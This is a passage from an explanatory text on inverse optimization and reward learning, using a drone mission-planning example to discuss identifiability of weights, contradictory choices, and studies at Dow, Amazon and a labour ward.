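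Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out exactly which changes to the reward can never be detected from various kinds of data, even in unlimited amounts. The choices of a planner who always acts optimally reveal little beyond which actions are best. These choices are consistent with any reward that makes the same actions best in the states the planner visits, as long as the reward in unvisited states is low enough that going there does not become worthwhile.

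A planner who makes mistakes can reveal more about r than a perfectly consistent one. Suppose someone often faces a choice between 12 extra minutes and 3 extra risk points, and takes the longer plan 55% of the time. Under the maximum-entropy formula with β = 0.1 per minute, that frequency implies r = 4.67. A perfectly consistent planner would reveal only whether r is above or below 4. But the extra precision comes from the assumed formula for mistakes, and with β = 0.2 the same frequency implies r = 4.33.

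For planners who follow such a formula with a known β, Skalse and colleagues prove that a complete description of their behaviour leaves two ambiguities in the reward. These are potential shaping and *redistribution*, which moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's expected reward. For example, if every crossing of a defended valley in the archive had a 5% chance of losing the drone, adding 1 to the reward for each drone that gets through and subtracting 19 for each drone lost would change the expected reward by 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 19 = 0. The planner's behaviour would stay the same. If the chance of loss later rose to 20%, the same change would lower the expected reward of a crossing by 3.

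Redistribution can make a learned reward useless in a new environment. Wherever the odds of the outcomes differ from those in the old environment, we can pick any expected value for each action, and some reward that fits the old data perfectly will produce it. This result depends on letting the reward vary freely with the outcome of each step. In the valley example, past missions with different odds of losing a drone would rule out the change if they were all scored with the same weight for a lost drone.

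### A test for ambiguity

Researchers have usually acknowledged these ambiguities more often than they have measured them. Dong and Zeng published a procedure for checking whether a fitted model is identifiable:

1. Fit the parameters to the records.
2. Generate many efficient plans from the fitted model.
3. Search for the parameters furthest from the fitted ones under which all those plans are still efficient.
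4. If the distance is above zero, treat the model as non-identifiable.

The same idea works for the two drones, using the recorded plans instead of generated ones. The incenter of the interval is r = 4.01. The value furthest from it that is still consistent with both choices is r = 5, a distance of 0.99, so the records do not determine r.

With many weights, the search in step 3 is a hard optimization problem, which Dong and Zeng approximate by checking a finite sample of preferences. The distance also depends on units. Most importantly, a large distance may not matter in practice, because widely different weights can lead to the same recommended plan.

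### Does the ambiguity change the next plan?

Suppose a new mission offers two plans, one that takes 12 more minutes and one that carries 3 more risk points. The plans are equally good at r = 4, which lies inside the interval from 3.33 to 5, so the records don't determine which is better. If avoiding the 3 points takes 30 more minutes instead, the plans are equally good at r = 10. The shorter, riskier plan is then better for every value in the interval, and the staff can choose it without a more precise estimate of r.

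The table adds a case with 6 more minutes. A plan's shortfall is how many minutes worse it scores than the better plan, over all values of r from 3.33 to 5.

| Extra minutes to avoid 3 risk points | Better plan changes at | Shortfall of the longer plan | Shortfall of the riskier plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | r = 2 | 0 | 4 to 9 |
| 12 | r = 4 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 3 |
| 30 | r = 10 | 15 to 20 | 0 |

Zheng and colleagues use ranges like these to decide whether an organization should replace an old plan after conditions change. They calculate the plan's smallest and largest shortfall under the new conditions, across all the weights that would have made it optimal under the old conditions. If the largest shortfall is within a chosen tolerance, the plan is still adequate. If even the smallest exceeds the tolerance, the organization should look for a new plan. If the tolerance falls between the two,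 the answer depends on weights that the old plan does not determine.

In an example with six candidate plans and three weights, the observed plan is optimal under 40.6% of all possible nonnegative weights that sum to 1. If conditions change only how much costs vary around the same averages, the shortfall is exactly zero for every compatible set of weights. If the old plan's cost rises slightly, the shortfall ranges from 0 to 0.088 depending on the weights. The verdict is then indeterminate because the tolerance, 0.005, falls within that range. After a larger rise, the shortfall ranges from 0.084 to 0.335. This range is almost three times as wide, but it lies entirely above the tolerance, so the plan needs replacing under every compatible set of weights.

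More data on the new conditions cannot resolve an indeterminate case, because the range comes from missing information about preferences. Such data only make the estimate of each end of the range more accurate.

Zheng and colleagues also applied their monitoring method to Atlanta's police zones, where planners trade response time against workload. The plan they studied ran from December 2011 to March 2019, and the method first flagged the plan as inadequate in June 2016. That result used a single fitted value of the trade-off, so it is weaker evidence than a result that holds for every compatible value. A separate analysis supports it, since the variation in workload between zones was about 18% higher in 2017 than in 2016.

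### Narrowing the set

A new mission narrows the interval for r only if the better plan changes at a value of r inside that interval. A choice between 40 more minutes and 12 more risk points changes at 3.33, so it adds nothing to Mission 1 if the planner is consistent. A choice between 12 more minutes and 3 more risk points changes at 4, so it would narrow the interval to either 3.33 to 4 or 4 to 5. A staff cannot arrange real missions for this purpose, but it can set exercises. If each exercise splits the remaining interval in half, five choices reduce its width from 1.67 minutes per point to about 0.05. Preference learning in AI alignment uses questions chosen to narrow the set of possible weights in much the same way.

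Zheng and colleagues note that, in general, when a planner keeps the same weights in several environments, the compatible weights are those consistent with the planner's choices in all of them. Adding an environment can therefore never widen the set. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two kinds of data reduces ambiguity whenever each kind rules out something that the other permits. They also find that most kinds of data leave similar ambiguities within one environment, which is a reason to look for different environments before adding a new kind of data.

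Prior weights are the easiest remedy, because the usual "nearest weights" rule uses them to fill any gap the records leave. Suppose one staff's manual gives r = 3.5 and another's gives 4.5. The first staff's software would accept 3 more risk points to save 12 minutes, and the second's would not. Missions 1 and 2 change neither value, so this disagreement comes entirely from the manuals. Reporting which weights the records changed would help, because a weight that never affected a past choice keeps its prior value.

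Outside knowledge can also fix some parameters directly. In Dong and Zeng's example of two indistinguishable problems, the fit recovers the coefficients of one variable's linear terms if the analyst already knows all the others.

### Planning against a set of weights

The software can also plan without settling on one set of weights. Lin, Delage and Chan (2024), in *Conformal Inverse Optimization*, build a set of plausible weights from past plans and choose the new plan by its worst score over that set. Their method works as follows:

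1. Divide the past plans into a training group and a validation group.
2. Fit one set of weights to the training group by any standard method.
3. For each validation plan, find the smallest angle through which the fitted weights must turn to make that plan optimal.
4. Choose an angle large enough for a fraction γ of the validation plans, with a small correction for sample size. For γ = 90% and 20 validation plans, it must cover 19 of them.
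5. For each new mission, choose the plan whose worst score is lowest over all weights within that angle.

If new missions and planners come from the same distribution as the old ones, the set has at least a probability γ of containing weights that make the next planner's choice optimal.

The argument for this extra work is that the estimated weights can make a poor plan tie with the best one. In an example by Lin and colleagues, one plan uses 1 unit of one feature and another uses 100 units of a second feature. The true weights are equal, and although people's perceptions of them vary widely, over 99% of people would choose the first plan. But with enough records, minimizing total suboptimality gives the weights at which the two plans tie, because both are then optimal. If software picks at random among the tied plans and their mixtures, its choice is on average 35 worse than the best plan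 under the true weights. Planning against the set reduces this gap to zero.

In simulations with 1,000 decision-makers, planning against the set reduced the excess cost under the true weights by 20–30% in route planning and 40–57% in a packing problem. The excess cost that the decision-makers perceived also fell, by 13.5–23%. However, with only 160 past decisions (still more than twice as many as in the Dow archive), the method had no benefit in route planning, because there were too few decisions to both fit the weights and calibrate the angle.

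The method's set mainly covers disagreement between people, not the ambiguity in r, because the validation plans widen it only when the fitted weights fail to explain them. If Missions 1 and 2 were the validation plans and the fitted r were 4.01, the angle would be zero and the set would shrink to a single point, even though every r from 3.33 to 5 fits. To allow for this ambiguity, a staff would have to plan against the inverse-feasible set. Inverse optimization can supply such sets directly in linear problems, but the version in *Inverse-Optimization-Based Uncertainty Set for Robust Linear Optimization* (2023) does not work for plans with discrete decisions.

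Planning for the worst score also brings back the problem of scale. Rescaling a single set of weights doesn't change which plan is best, but scale can affect the choice when the software compares scores across different sets of weights. Suppose the new mission allows either 42 minutes with 2 risk points or 30 minutes with 5. If a minute has a fixed weight of 1, every score rises with r, so the worst case is always r = 5 and the longer plan has the lower score, 52 against 55. Lin and colleagues instead give every weight vector a length of 1. The worst case for both plans is then r = 3.33, and the shorter plan has the lower score, 13.4 against 14.0.

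A staff could instead compare each plan's largest shortfall in minutes. For this mission, it is 2 minutes for the longer plan and 3 minutes for the shorter, riskier plan, so the longer plan is the safer one to propose. If the planner then switches to the shorter plan because of the trade-off, r must be at most 4.

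## What can be learned when planners' choices contradict each other?

No single r explains both Mission 1 (at least 3.33) and Mission 3 (at most 2). The fitting methods return a value anyway, but whether a staff should use it depends on why the choices conflict. At least five explanations fit the three missions:

- **A slip.** The planner's r is 4, and Mission 3 was a mistake. The chosen plan scored 70 and the rejected one 62, so the mistake cost 8 minutes.
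- **A second planner.** Someone with r = 4 planned Missions 1 and 2, and someone with r = 1.5 planned Mission 3.
- **A change of priorities.** One person planned all three, but replacement drones arrived after Mission 2, and the planner's r fell from 4 to 1.5.
- **Information the software never received.** The planner had a fresh report that put the risk of the chosen plan in Mission 3 below 8 points, not at the recorded 10. With that figure, r = 4 explains all three choices.
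- **A missing feature.** Any plan above 4 risk points needs a senior officer's signature, and the planner would accept 20 extra minutes to avoid asking for one. With r = 1 and this penalty, the chosen plans score 54, 53 and 60, and the rejected ones 60, 65 and 64.

Three missions can't separate these explanations. A larger archive might, provided that it records who planned each mission, when, and with what reports.

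| Explanation | Where contradictions should appear | What to use next |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | Scattered, and often reversed on a second look | One r fitted to all choices |
| Second planner | Between planners, rarely within one planner's missions | A separate r for each planner |
| Changed priorities | Between early and late missions | An r fitted to missions since the change |
| Unseen information | On days with reports the software lacked | The old r, with corrected risk figures |
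| Missing feature | Where plans differ on that feature, whoever planned them | A new r, fitted with the feature included |

### When a compromise describes nobody

Averaging is suited to contradictions caused by slips. If a planner's errors fall evenly on both sides of the true r, they tend to cancel out as the record grows, although the choice of loss function can still bias the result. In the other four cases, more data only makes the average more precise.

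Suppose one planner has r = 1.5 and another has r = 4.5, and the software uses the average of 3. A new mission has three possible plans.

| Plan | Minutes | Risk points | Score at r = 1.5 | Score at r = 3 | Score at r = 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 20 | 10 | 35 | 50 | 65 |
| Middle | 31 | 6 | 40 | 49 | 58 |
| Safe | 45 | 2 | 48 | 51 | 54 |

The software proposes the middle plan, which neither planner would choose.

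Dong and Zeng construct a case in which pooling even reverses people's inferred aims. Everyone chooses two quantities under the same constraints. One group mainly wants the first quantity to be small, the other mainly wants the second to be small, and both choose optimally. An analyst who treats all the choices as noisy copies of one best plan, and minimizes the squared distance to them, gets a point inside the permitted region, which is optimal only if all the weights are zero. If the analyst requires a point on the boundary, the closest one is optimal only for someone who wants both quantities to be as large as possible. More observations from the same two groups would not correct this.

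### Could any score explain the choices?

Whether choices contradict each other depends on the class of scores being considered. No constant r can explain the choices in both missions 1 and 3, but the signature example shows that a score with a jump can. Economists call a test of whether any score in a class can explain a set of choices a *revealed-preference* test.

In Mission 1, the planner chose a plan with 50 minutes and 4 risk points over one with 30 minutes and 10 points. In Mission 3, the planner chose the 30-minute plan over one with 38 minutes and 6 points. These choices rank the three plans without a cycle, and Mission 2 doesn't add one. Some score that favours less time and less risk therefore explains all the choices.

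The choices don't fit a stricter class of scores, in which a blend of two plans is never worse than the worse of the two. The blend one third of the way from the plan with 50 minutes and 4 points of risk to the plan with 30 minutes and 10 points has 43.3 minutes and 6 points, so it must be at least as good as the 30-minute plan. The 38-minute plan also has 6 points but is faster than the blend, so it must be better than the 30-minute plan. Yet the planner chose the 30-minute plan over it. If neither choice was a mistake, the planner cared more about getting from 6 points to 4 than from 10 to 6, which suggests a threshold such as the signature rule.

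*Afriat's theorem*, which Sydney Afriat published in 1967, gives a general test for consumers who buy quantities of goods within a budget. Let αₜ be the prices on occasion t and βₜ the quantities bought. An increasing, concave utility explains every purchase if and only if there are numbers uₜ and λₜ > 0 such that, for every pair of occasions s and t,

uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ αₜ·(βₛ − βₜ).

Here uₜ is the utility of the purchase on occasion t, and λₜ is the utility of one more unit of money on that occasion. The inequality limits how much more utility another purchase can have, given what it would have cost at the prices on occasion t. A linear program can check whether any values of uₜ and λₜ satisfy the inequality for every pair of purchases, so the analyst doesn't have to guess the form of the utility function.

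Snow and Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Multi-Agent Inverse Learning for Sensor Networks*, apply a group version of this test to uncrewed aircraft. They use radar tracking to infer whether someone else's aircraft are coordinating. The radar's signal settings replace prices, the aircraft's manoeuvres replace purchases, and the budget is a limit on how precisely the radar can track the group as a whole. The aircraft count as coordinating if no manoeuvre within that limit could serve one of them better without serving another worse. If the inequalities have a solution, it also gives a possible utility for each aircraft.

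Radar measurements are noisy, so even a coordinated group may fail the exact test. Snow and Krishnamurthy therefore calculate the smallest relaxation that makes the inequalities solvable and compare it with the relaxation that noise alone could require. This lets the user set an upper limit on the probability of wrongly declaring a coordinated group uncoordinated. In simulations with three aircraft and ten time steps, the test detected coordinated groups at every noise level tried. Random movement became harder to tell from coordination as the noise grew.

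A staff could run a similar test on its own planners, but passing would be weak evidence. Any single choice fits some utility function, and a short record of choices may pass by chance. A failure is more informative, because it means no weights within the tested class can reconcile the choices.

### Scoring the fit

A consistency test gives a yes or a no. In their paper on goodness of fit, Chan and colleagues propose a score between 0 and 1 for linear programs, which they call the *coefficient of complementarity*, ρ:

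ρ = 1 − (misfit of the best weights) / (average misfit of the reference weights).

Each constraint has one reference set of weights, chosen so that every plan on the constraint's boundary would be as good as the constraint allows. The formula resembles R² in regression, which compares a model's errors with those from guessing the mean.

For example, suppose a planner can divide up to 10 flying hours between two sites and assigns 4 to the north and 5 to the south, leaving one unused. The three constraints are that neither site can have negative hours and that the total can't exceed 10. Weights that only favour fewer northern hours have a misfit of 4, and weights that only favour fewer southern hours have a misfit of 5. Weights that value an hour at either site equally have a misfit of 0.5, because the weights' absolute values must sum to 1, so each weight is 0.5 and one hour is unused. The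 average of the three misfits is 3.17, so ρ = 1 − 0.5/3.17 = 0.84. If the planner had assigned 2.5 hours to each site, all three misfits would be 2.5 and ρ would be 0.

Chan and colleagues define ρ for one observed plan and leave the case of several plans to later work. A rough equivalent for the three missions is one minus the ratio of the lowest total loss to the average loss at the three exchange rates where one of the missions is a tie. The losses at those rates are 8, 5.33 and 12 minutes, with the lowest at r = 3.33, so the score is 0.37. One exchange rate explains the record poorly, but we can't tell from the score whether the cause is a second planner or a missing feature.

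Adding features can never lower ρ, just as adding variables to a regression never lowers R². Adding the signature penalty would raise the score for the three missions to 1, but a model with two adjustable numbers can easily fit three choices. Keeping the penalty is justified only if it also helps predict choices in missions that the analyst did not use to find it.

### Sorting planners into groups

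If the archive doesn't identify the planners, or has too few missions for each one, an analyst can estimate groups and their weights together. Dong and Zeng found a connection between inferring several people's trade-offs and *K-means clustering*, a standard method that sorts points into K groups around K averages, and built one of their algorithms on it. A simple version for drone planners would work like this:

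1. Choose a number of groups K and a starting exchange rate for each.
2. Assign each planner's missions to the group whose rate explains them with the smallest total loss.
3. Refit each group's rate to its own missions.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no planner changes group.

If we treat the three missions as the work of three people and start with two groups, at rates of 1 and 4, Mission 1 fits the group at 4 and Mission 3 fits the group at 1, both with zero loss. Mission 2 fits either group equally well. This removes the contradiction, but two groups can reconcile almost any pair of conflicting choices. With as many groups as missions, every record fits perfectly unless a planner chose a plan that was worse than an alternative on every feature. An analyst therefore has to choose the number of groups, K, by testing predictions on missions left out of the fit.

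Dong and Zeng also estimate how preferences are spread across a population. They argue that this is more useful than a precise estimate for each person when the population is very large, such as a company's customers. A headquarters with five planners has more reason to know each one's rate. It also has to check that the groups it finds are groups of planners, because missions in good and bad weather could form equally distinct groups.

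### Do hidden circumstances explain the differences?

*Latent-context* models add unobserved numbers to the score and estimate them from each planner's behaviour. These numbers can represent the planner's attitude, a private source of information, or anything else the records omit, but they may also duplicate information already in the records.

Vaidheeswaran, Jayakody and colleagues (2026), in *Does Latent Context Help?*, tested which happens in practice using 3,186 voyages by 202 cargo ships and tankers in the Canadian Arctic. They compared three models of how ships choose their next move on a map of hexagonal cells. The first used a weighted sum of features, with the same weights for every ship. The second used a nonlinear score, also shared by all ships, which can make ice matter more on one route than another. The third kept the nonlinear score and added eight hidden numbers for each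 ship, estimated from three of its voyages.

On 41 ships held out of training, the shared nonlinear score raised the average likelihood of the real moves by 50.9% over the weighted sum. Adding the hidden numbers lowered it by 16.5%. An analyst who compared only the weighted sum and the latent-context model would have found the latter better, and might have credited the hidden numbers with a gain that came from the nonlinear score.

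The ships behaved differently, mainly in speed, but most of the difference came from where they were sailing. Among voyages on routes with enough traffic to compare, subtracting each route's average reduced the ratio of variation in speed between ships to variation among each ship's own voyages from 3.66 to 0.44. The hidden numbers affected the model's scores, but they largely encoded known properties of the ships. Even after the researchers removed those properties from the data, the shared model predicted better.

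This is good evidence against assuming that different behaviour means different preferences, but weaker evidence against latent context in general. The models covered only the choice of direction, although the ships differed most in speed, and nobody observed what the operators intended. The result also depended on the software. An older implementation with hidden numbers for each ship predicted moves better than any of the three main models, but new agents trained on its scores did not reliably reach their destinations. The shared nonlinear score predicted single moves better than the weighted sum, but it produced complete routes that were 12 to 14 times too long.

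The study's check is easy to adapt to a planning staff. If planner P always works in the mountains and planner Q over open water, the analyst should compare their choices on similar missions, or add terrain to the features, before giving each a separate r. If an unexplained difference remains, a personal r or some hidden information becomes a more plausible explanation.

### Limiting the damage from bad choices

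Software that updates its weights after every mission has to handle contradictions without an analyst's help. *Finite and Corruption-Robust Regret Bounds in Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (Oki and Sakaue, 2026) gives a method that detects some of them automatically. It applies to problems such as choosing a fixed number of sites from a list, where each site has its own value and swapping one site for another can improve any plan that isn't the best.

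If a planner picks the northern site when they could have picked the southern one instead, the software draws an arrow from north to south, meaning that north is worth more. Suppose the planner later picks south over east, and then east over north. The arrows now form a circle, so at least one of the three choices was not optimal. The arrows don't show which one, so the software deletes them all and starts again.

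With d sites and C bad choices, total regret stays within a constant multiple of (C + 1) d log d, however long the software runs. Nobody needs to know C in advance. For ten sites, the proof allows about 33 wrong proposals between restarts. A bad choice may go unnoticed for some time, but it does no harm while the software's proposals still match the planner's choices.

The argument also seems to apply to a genuine change of priorities, which Oki and Sakaue do not discuss. A planner who never errs can't produce a circle while the order of the sites stays the same, so each change causes at most one restart. The method doesn't cover the two-drone problem, where the plans share weights for minutes and risk. It also needs every site to have a different value, because a planner who is indifferent between two sites may choose one and later the other, creating a circle without making a mistake.

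*Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) covers any kind of plan with a linear score and measures bad choices by size instead of counting them. If the planner's r is 4 and the software proposes the better plan in Mission 3, the planner's choice adds 8 minutes to C, the total size of the bad choices, whereas Oki and Sakaue would count it as one bad choice. The regret stays within a constant multiple of d + C, where d is now the number of weights. An AI system found the main proof, which covers planners whose choices are never worse than the software's proposals, and the researchers verified it.

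The method needs an upper limit on C in advance. Its steps shrink so quickly that the weights can move only a limited total distance in the software's lifetime. Enough misleading choices early on can use up that distance and leave the weights permanently wrong, even if every later choice is correct.

A lasting change in priorities could have the same effect. The simpler gradient rule with a fixed step avoids this problem. Suppose the step size is 0.2, a planner's r drops from 4 to 1.5, and the plans differ by 4 risk points each time. The planner can then bring the software's value down to 1.6 in three corrections. But a single slip of the same kind would also lower the value by 0.8, so staff who know their priorities have changed should enter the change directly.

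### Whose weights should count?

If commanders really do trade off objectives at different rates, a staff has to decide whose rates to use. Past choices can show how the rates differ but not which ones the staff should use.

The case for using one commander's weights is that the commander is responsible for the mission and can inspect r and reject it. The main drawback is having less data to infer them from. If five people had written equal shares of the 70 plans in the Dow study, each would have supplied 14. With seven features, the formula of Fatemi and colleagues would give an upper limit on the failure rate above 100%, which guarantees nothing. A new commander would have no past plans to infer weights from.

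An average r makes more sense when one plan has to serve several commanders, for instance because they share a pool of drones. It can then be a reasonable compromise even if it describes none of them. In the three-plan example, the middle plan is 5 minutes worse than the best plan by one planner's score and 4 minutes worse by the other's. Its total of 9 is lower than the fast plan's 11 and the safe plan's 13. Averaging r also favors the middle plan, because if a minute has a weight of 1 for everyone, adding up the planners' scores gives the same ranking as using their average r.

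But the result depends on what one averages. The same two planners accept 0.67 and 0.22 risk points to save a minute. The average is 0.44, which corresponds to r = 2.25, and at that rate the fast plan wins. Averaging minutes per point assumes that a minute matters equally to both planners, while averaging points per minute assumes that a risk point does. Past choices determine each planner's weights only up to scale, so they cannot show which assumption is right.

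The weights can be set by rank, following the chain of command. A senior commander might fix the range of acceptable r, and subordinates' past plans could determine the value within it. This respects the senior commander's authority to accept risk, but if junior staff write most of the detailed plans, the data may contain little evidence of how the commander uses that authority.

There is also a good case for setting weights by type of mission, since a search for survivors and a routine survey can justify different exchange rates even under the same commander. In the Arctic study, routes explained more of the ships' behaviour than the ships' identities did, which is some indirect support for this approach. But each extra category leaves fewer missions to learn from in each one. One way to limit this problem is to fit a common r first and use it as the prior for each mission type, with a penalty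 for moving away from it. The estimate for a mission type can then move far from the common value only if that type has a long, consistent record.

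## How well has this worked with real planners?

Researchers have tested many of the methods described so far only on simulated planners. They set a simulated planner's weights themselves, so they can check whether a method recovers them. Nobody knows a working planner's true weights, so studies of working planners have to judge success in other ways. Two inverse-optimization studies from August 2026 show how difficult that is. One concerns production planning at a Dow Chemical plant, and the other covers a wider range of expert decisions.

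### Production planners at Dow

Dixit and colleagues compared three models by how well they predicted the 20 Dow plans not used for fitting. The first counted only the cost of holding stock, which was the only cost with a known price. The second added four penalties for stock outside its preferred ranges. The third also penalized production gaps and cycles of unusual length, for seven weights in total. The error in predicted stock levels fell with each addition. The first model predicted much lower stock than the planners actually kept, so they were clearly not just minimizing holding cost. Outperforming this weak baseline shows that the extra features matter, but it doesn't show that their weights are right.

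The researchers then turned the fitted weights into 11 statements about how the planners think and put them to an expert planner, who confirmed nine and rejected two. One confirmed statement had surprised the researchers. The fitted weight of holding cost was zero, and the planner explained that planners never calculate this cost explicitly but manage stock by keeping it within target ranges. The planner added that holding cost still matters. The zero also calls for caution because the fitting method includes a penalty that pushes small weights to zero, and the cost of holding stock overlaps with the penalties for having too much of it.

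The first rejected statement was that planners care more about stock at the end of a production run than at the start. The planner said that the start deserves more attention, if anything, because later revisions can still change the end. The statement was based on a single set of weights for the whole planning period, which gave a misleading result. When the researchers fitted separate weights for each quarter of the period, the start received more weight than the end, as the planner had said it should.

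The other rejected statement was that planners balance production gaps against stock shortages, which the fitted weights suggested because the weight on gaps was lower than the weights on shortages. The planner said that they hardly ever do this, and that they normally keep the plant running even at the risk of high stock costs. However, some past plans contained short gaps, for reasons the researchers do not know, and a very high weight on gaps would have made those plans look badly wrong. Software using the fitted weight might idle the plant on purpose to avoid an awkward stock level, which these planners would not do.

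The planner's agreement with nine of the eleven statements is less impressive than it sounds. Two of the statements, about the start and the end of a run, contradict each other, so the planner could not have confirmed both. Two others, that planners want consistent cycles and little downtime, repeat concerns from the interview that supplied the features. The confirmed statements about timing are more impressive, because the original list of concerns did not mention timing. According to the fitted weights, avoiding low stock matters most early in the plan and regular cycles matter more later. The planner agreed, explaining that early periods contain real orders while later ones depend on forecasts.

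Fitting separate weights for each quarter raises the number of weights from 7 to 28. With 50 training plans, the formula of Fatemi and colleagues would put the upper limit on the failure rate above 100%, even for perfectly consistent planners. The evidence for the larger model therefore comes from its predictions of the 20 held-out plans. A still larger model, which also had different weights for each product, predicted even better. The planner confirmed that some products get more attention than others, but the researchers never learned whether those were the products with higher weights in the model. They point out that a high weight on shortages of one product could also mean that its demand forecasts are consistently too low.

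Fitting took about 50 minutes for seven weights and nearly 17 hours for the largest model, which is acceptable for work done once, offline. The study did not measure whether the model's plans would have served Dow's customers better than the planners' own.

### Rules as well as weights

In the method of Holani and colleagues, the analyst lists candidate decision rules, and the method fits a reward for complying with each rule together with the weights. The signature rule from the drone example could be included as a reward of 20 minutes for any plan with at most 4 risk points. A planner can still break such a rule when the gain elsewhere is large enough.

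One of their tests shows that fitted weights can miss a planner's aim when the model omits a rule the planner follows. A simulated planner divided 15 products among three facilities to earn the highest return, but never made more than five products at any one of them. The analyst's model had three features: total return and two others that the planner ignored. Without any candidate rules, all three fitted weights were 1.00, so they didn't distinguish total return from the features the planner ignored. With the rules included, the weight of total return was 48.8 and the other two stayed at 1. The predictions then misplaced less than 0.5% of the production time. This took 500 training plans, ten times as many as the Dow study had.

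In another test, a simulated planner assigned five workers to ten periods and respected one worker's dislike of late shifts only when demand was low. The observed schedules scored on average 0.11% worse than the best ones under the fitted model. But when the researchers compared the two sets of schedules directly, the average error was 5.54%. Anyone who reads only the first figure would overestimate how often the model makes the same assignments as the planner.

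### Amazon drivers

Holani and colleagues' third test used real decisions. In 2021, Amazon released 6,112 routes by experienced delivery drivers in five American metropolitan areas and invited teams to predict the order of stops on 3,072 others. Drivers often depart from the shortest route because they know about parking, narrow streets and slow traffic. Amazon scored each prediction by how closely it matched the driver's route, with 0 for an exact match. The score combines how far the stops are out of order with the travel times involved in correcting the order.

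In *Inverse Optimization for Routing Problems*, Scroccaro, van Beek and colleagues (2025) applied inverse optimization to the same routes. Amazon divides each city into small zones, and about 85% of the time a driver's next stop was in the same zone. The researchers therefore learned a cost for travelling between each pair of zones, starting from the straight-line distance. For a new route, their software uses these costs to order the zones, then finds an efficient order for the stops within each.

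This general version scored 0.0535, which would have placed 11th among the 48 models in the competition's final round. The researchers then added three patterns that they and some of the contestants had noticed in the zone codes. Drivers tend to finish one group of zones before starting another, finish a larger region before leaving it, and move between zones with nearly consecutive codes. With penalties for breaking these patterns and a training algorithm adapted to routing, the score improved to 0.0302, which would have placed second. With only a fifth of the training routes, the score was 0.0334, which would also have placed second.

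Holani and colleagues tested the first two patterns as rules and learned how strongly drivers follow them. The table gives both groups' results; lower scores mean closer matches.

| Model | Study | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Distances between zones only | Holani and colleagues | 0.0633 |
| Two grouping rules added | Holani and colleagues | 0.0573 |
| Learned costs between zones, no rules | Holani and colleagues | 0.0571 |
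| Learned costs and two grouping rules | Holani and colleagues | 0.0533 |
| Learned costs, no patterns | Scroccaro and colleagues | 0.0535 |
| Learned costs and three patterns | Scroccaro and colleagues | 0.0302 |

Two rules improved the predictions about as much as learning a separate cost for every pair of zones. They also made the predicted routes more like the drivers'. The predicted routes moved between the smaller groups of zones 11–18% more often than the drivers did without the rules, and 2–6% less often with them. The large gap between the two research groups' best scores may come mostly from the third pattern, consecutive codes, although their training methods also differed.

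The third pattern is hard to interpret because a driver has no obvious reason to care about a zone's code. The codes may follow the geography, or the drivers may be following an order that somebody else planned, for example when loading the van. In the latter case, the model would have learned Amazon's system rather than the drivers' preferences. The similarity score cannot distinguish between these explanations.

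Scroccaro and colleagues report that at a score of 0.0302, about 32% of zones were in the wrong position. That percentage overstates the error, because moving one zone from the start of a route to the end shifts every other zone by one place. In one of their examples, 31.6% of the zones were out of position but close to where they should have been, and the route scored 0.0117.

For each new delivery request, the competition's winning method looked up similar past routes and extracted constraints on which stops should come first and which belong together. It inferred no weights. The teams in second and third place studied the drivers' patterns by hand and adjusted the travel times to match. Inverse optimization can therefore compete with good alternatives on this problem, but it has not clearly beaten them, and its best result relied on patterns that people had found first.

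Two differences limit what drone planners can take from these results. Amazon had already assigned the stops, so each driver chose only the order of deliveries, not how to divide tasks among several vehicles. The learned costs also apply only to particular pairs of zones, so Scroccaro and colleagues had to go back to straight-line distance when a test route included an unfamiliar zone. Drone planners who face new sites on every mission would need weights for features such as time and risk, which carry over from one site to another.

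### Ship defence and a labour ward

The older military work, the apprenticeship scheduler of Gombolay and colleagues described earlier, learns a *policy*, a rule for choosing the next action, instead of weights. It trains a standard classifier on pairs of actions, one that the expert took and one that the expert passed over. Subtracting the features of the rejected action from those of the chosen one gives an example labelled as a good choice, and the reverse subtraction gives an example labelled as a bad one. A second classifier predicts when the expert would wait instead of acting.

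The three drone missions show how a policy differs from a set of weights. The planner chose the slower plan in Mission 1, where it took 20 minutes longer, and the faster plan in Missions 2 and 3, where the slower plan would have taken 15 and 8 minutes longer. A classifier could learn the rule "take the slower plan if it takes at least 17.5 minutes longer, and otherwise the faster one". This rule reproduces all three choices, which no single exchange rate can do. But it makes no sense as a preference, because it doesn't account for risk and favors the slower plan only when the delay is large.

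The scheduler's best-known result, up to 95% correct actions after 15 demonstrations, comes from imitating a program rather than human planners. The program scheduled 20 tasks for two workers, applying a different rule depending on whether travel, shared equipment or deadlines were the main bottleneck. The result shows that the method can learn from little data, even when the right rule depends on circumstances. After some tuning, the scheduler reached at least 90% on average from five perfect schedules, or from 15 schedules in which one choice in five was wrong. Those errors were random, but if a human expert made the same mistake every time, the scheduler would learn it.

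For missile defence, the researchers collected 311 games from 35 people at a federally funded research centre. Some players had professional experience in ship defence, and others had only general knowledge of it. They played *Strike Group Defender*, a training game in which a ship uses five types of decoy to divert ten types of missile. Players gained 10,000 points for each missile neutralized, lost 5,000 for each hit, and lost between 25 and 1,000 for each decoy they used. Scores also changed slightly with the time missiles spent following a decoy or the ship.

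The game's designers set these points, and so decided how to weigh decoys against missile hits. Stopping a missile instead of taking a hit is worth 15,000 points, equal to the penalty for using 15 of the most heavily penalized decoys. Because the scoring was fixed, the researchers could compare their scheduler directly with the players. Its advantage over the average expert, described earlier, is less impressive than it sounds, because it learned from perfect schedules while the average included the players' failures. Copying the best players, without improving on them, may be enough to beat the average one, and would still be useful to a navy.

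The hospital data came from seven nurses who manage the labour ward at a Boston hospital. They assign a nurse and a room to each patient, and may delay or bring forward planned procedures. In two and a half hours on a detailed simulation of the ward, they made more than 3,013 decisions. The 90% acceptance rate for the system's high-quality recommendations is most informative if the same nurses also reject poor ones, since a nurse who accepts everything would give any system a perfect score.

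Gombolay and colleagues contrast their approach with PTIME, an assistant for scheduling meetings. Its developers gave users long questionnaires about their preferences, converted the answers into a mathematical objective and solved for the best time. After about a decade of development, users accepted only 60% of its suggestions. The developers concluded that an assistant has to earn trust and should support the user's way of working instead of replacing it. Comparing this 60% with the hospital figure of 90% is not a fair test of the methods, because the tasks were different and the hospital figure counts only high-quality recommendations. Still, PTIME shows that people may reject many plans built from preferences they stated themselves.

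### Using experts' plans to speed up a search

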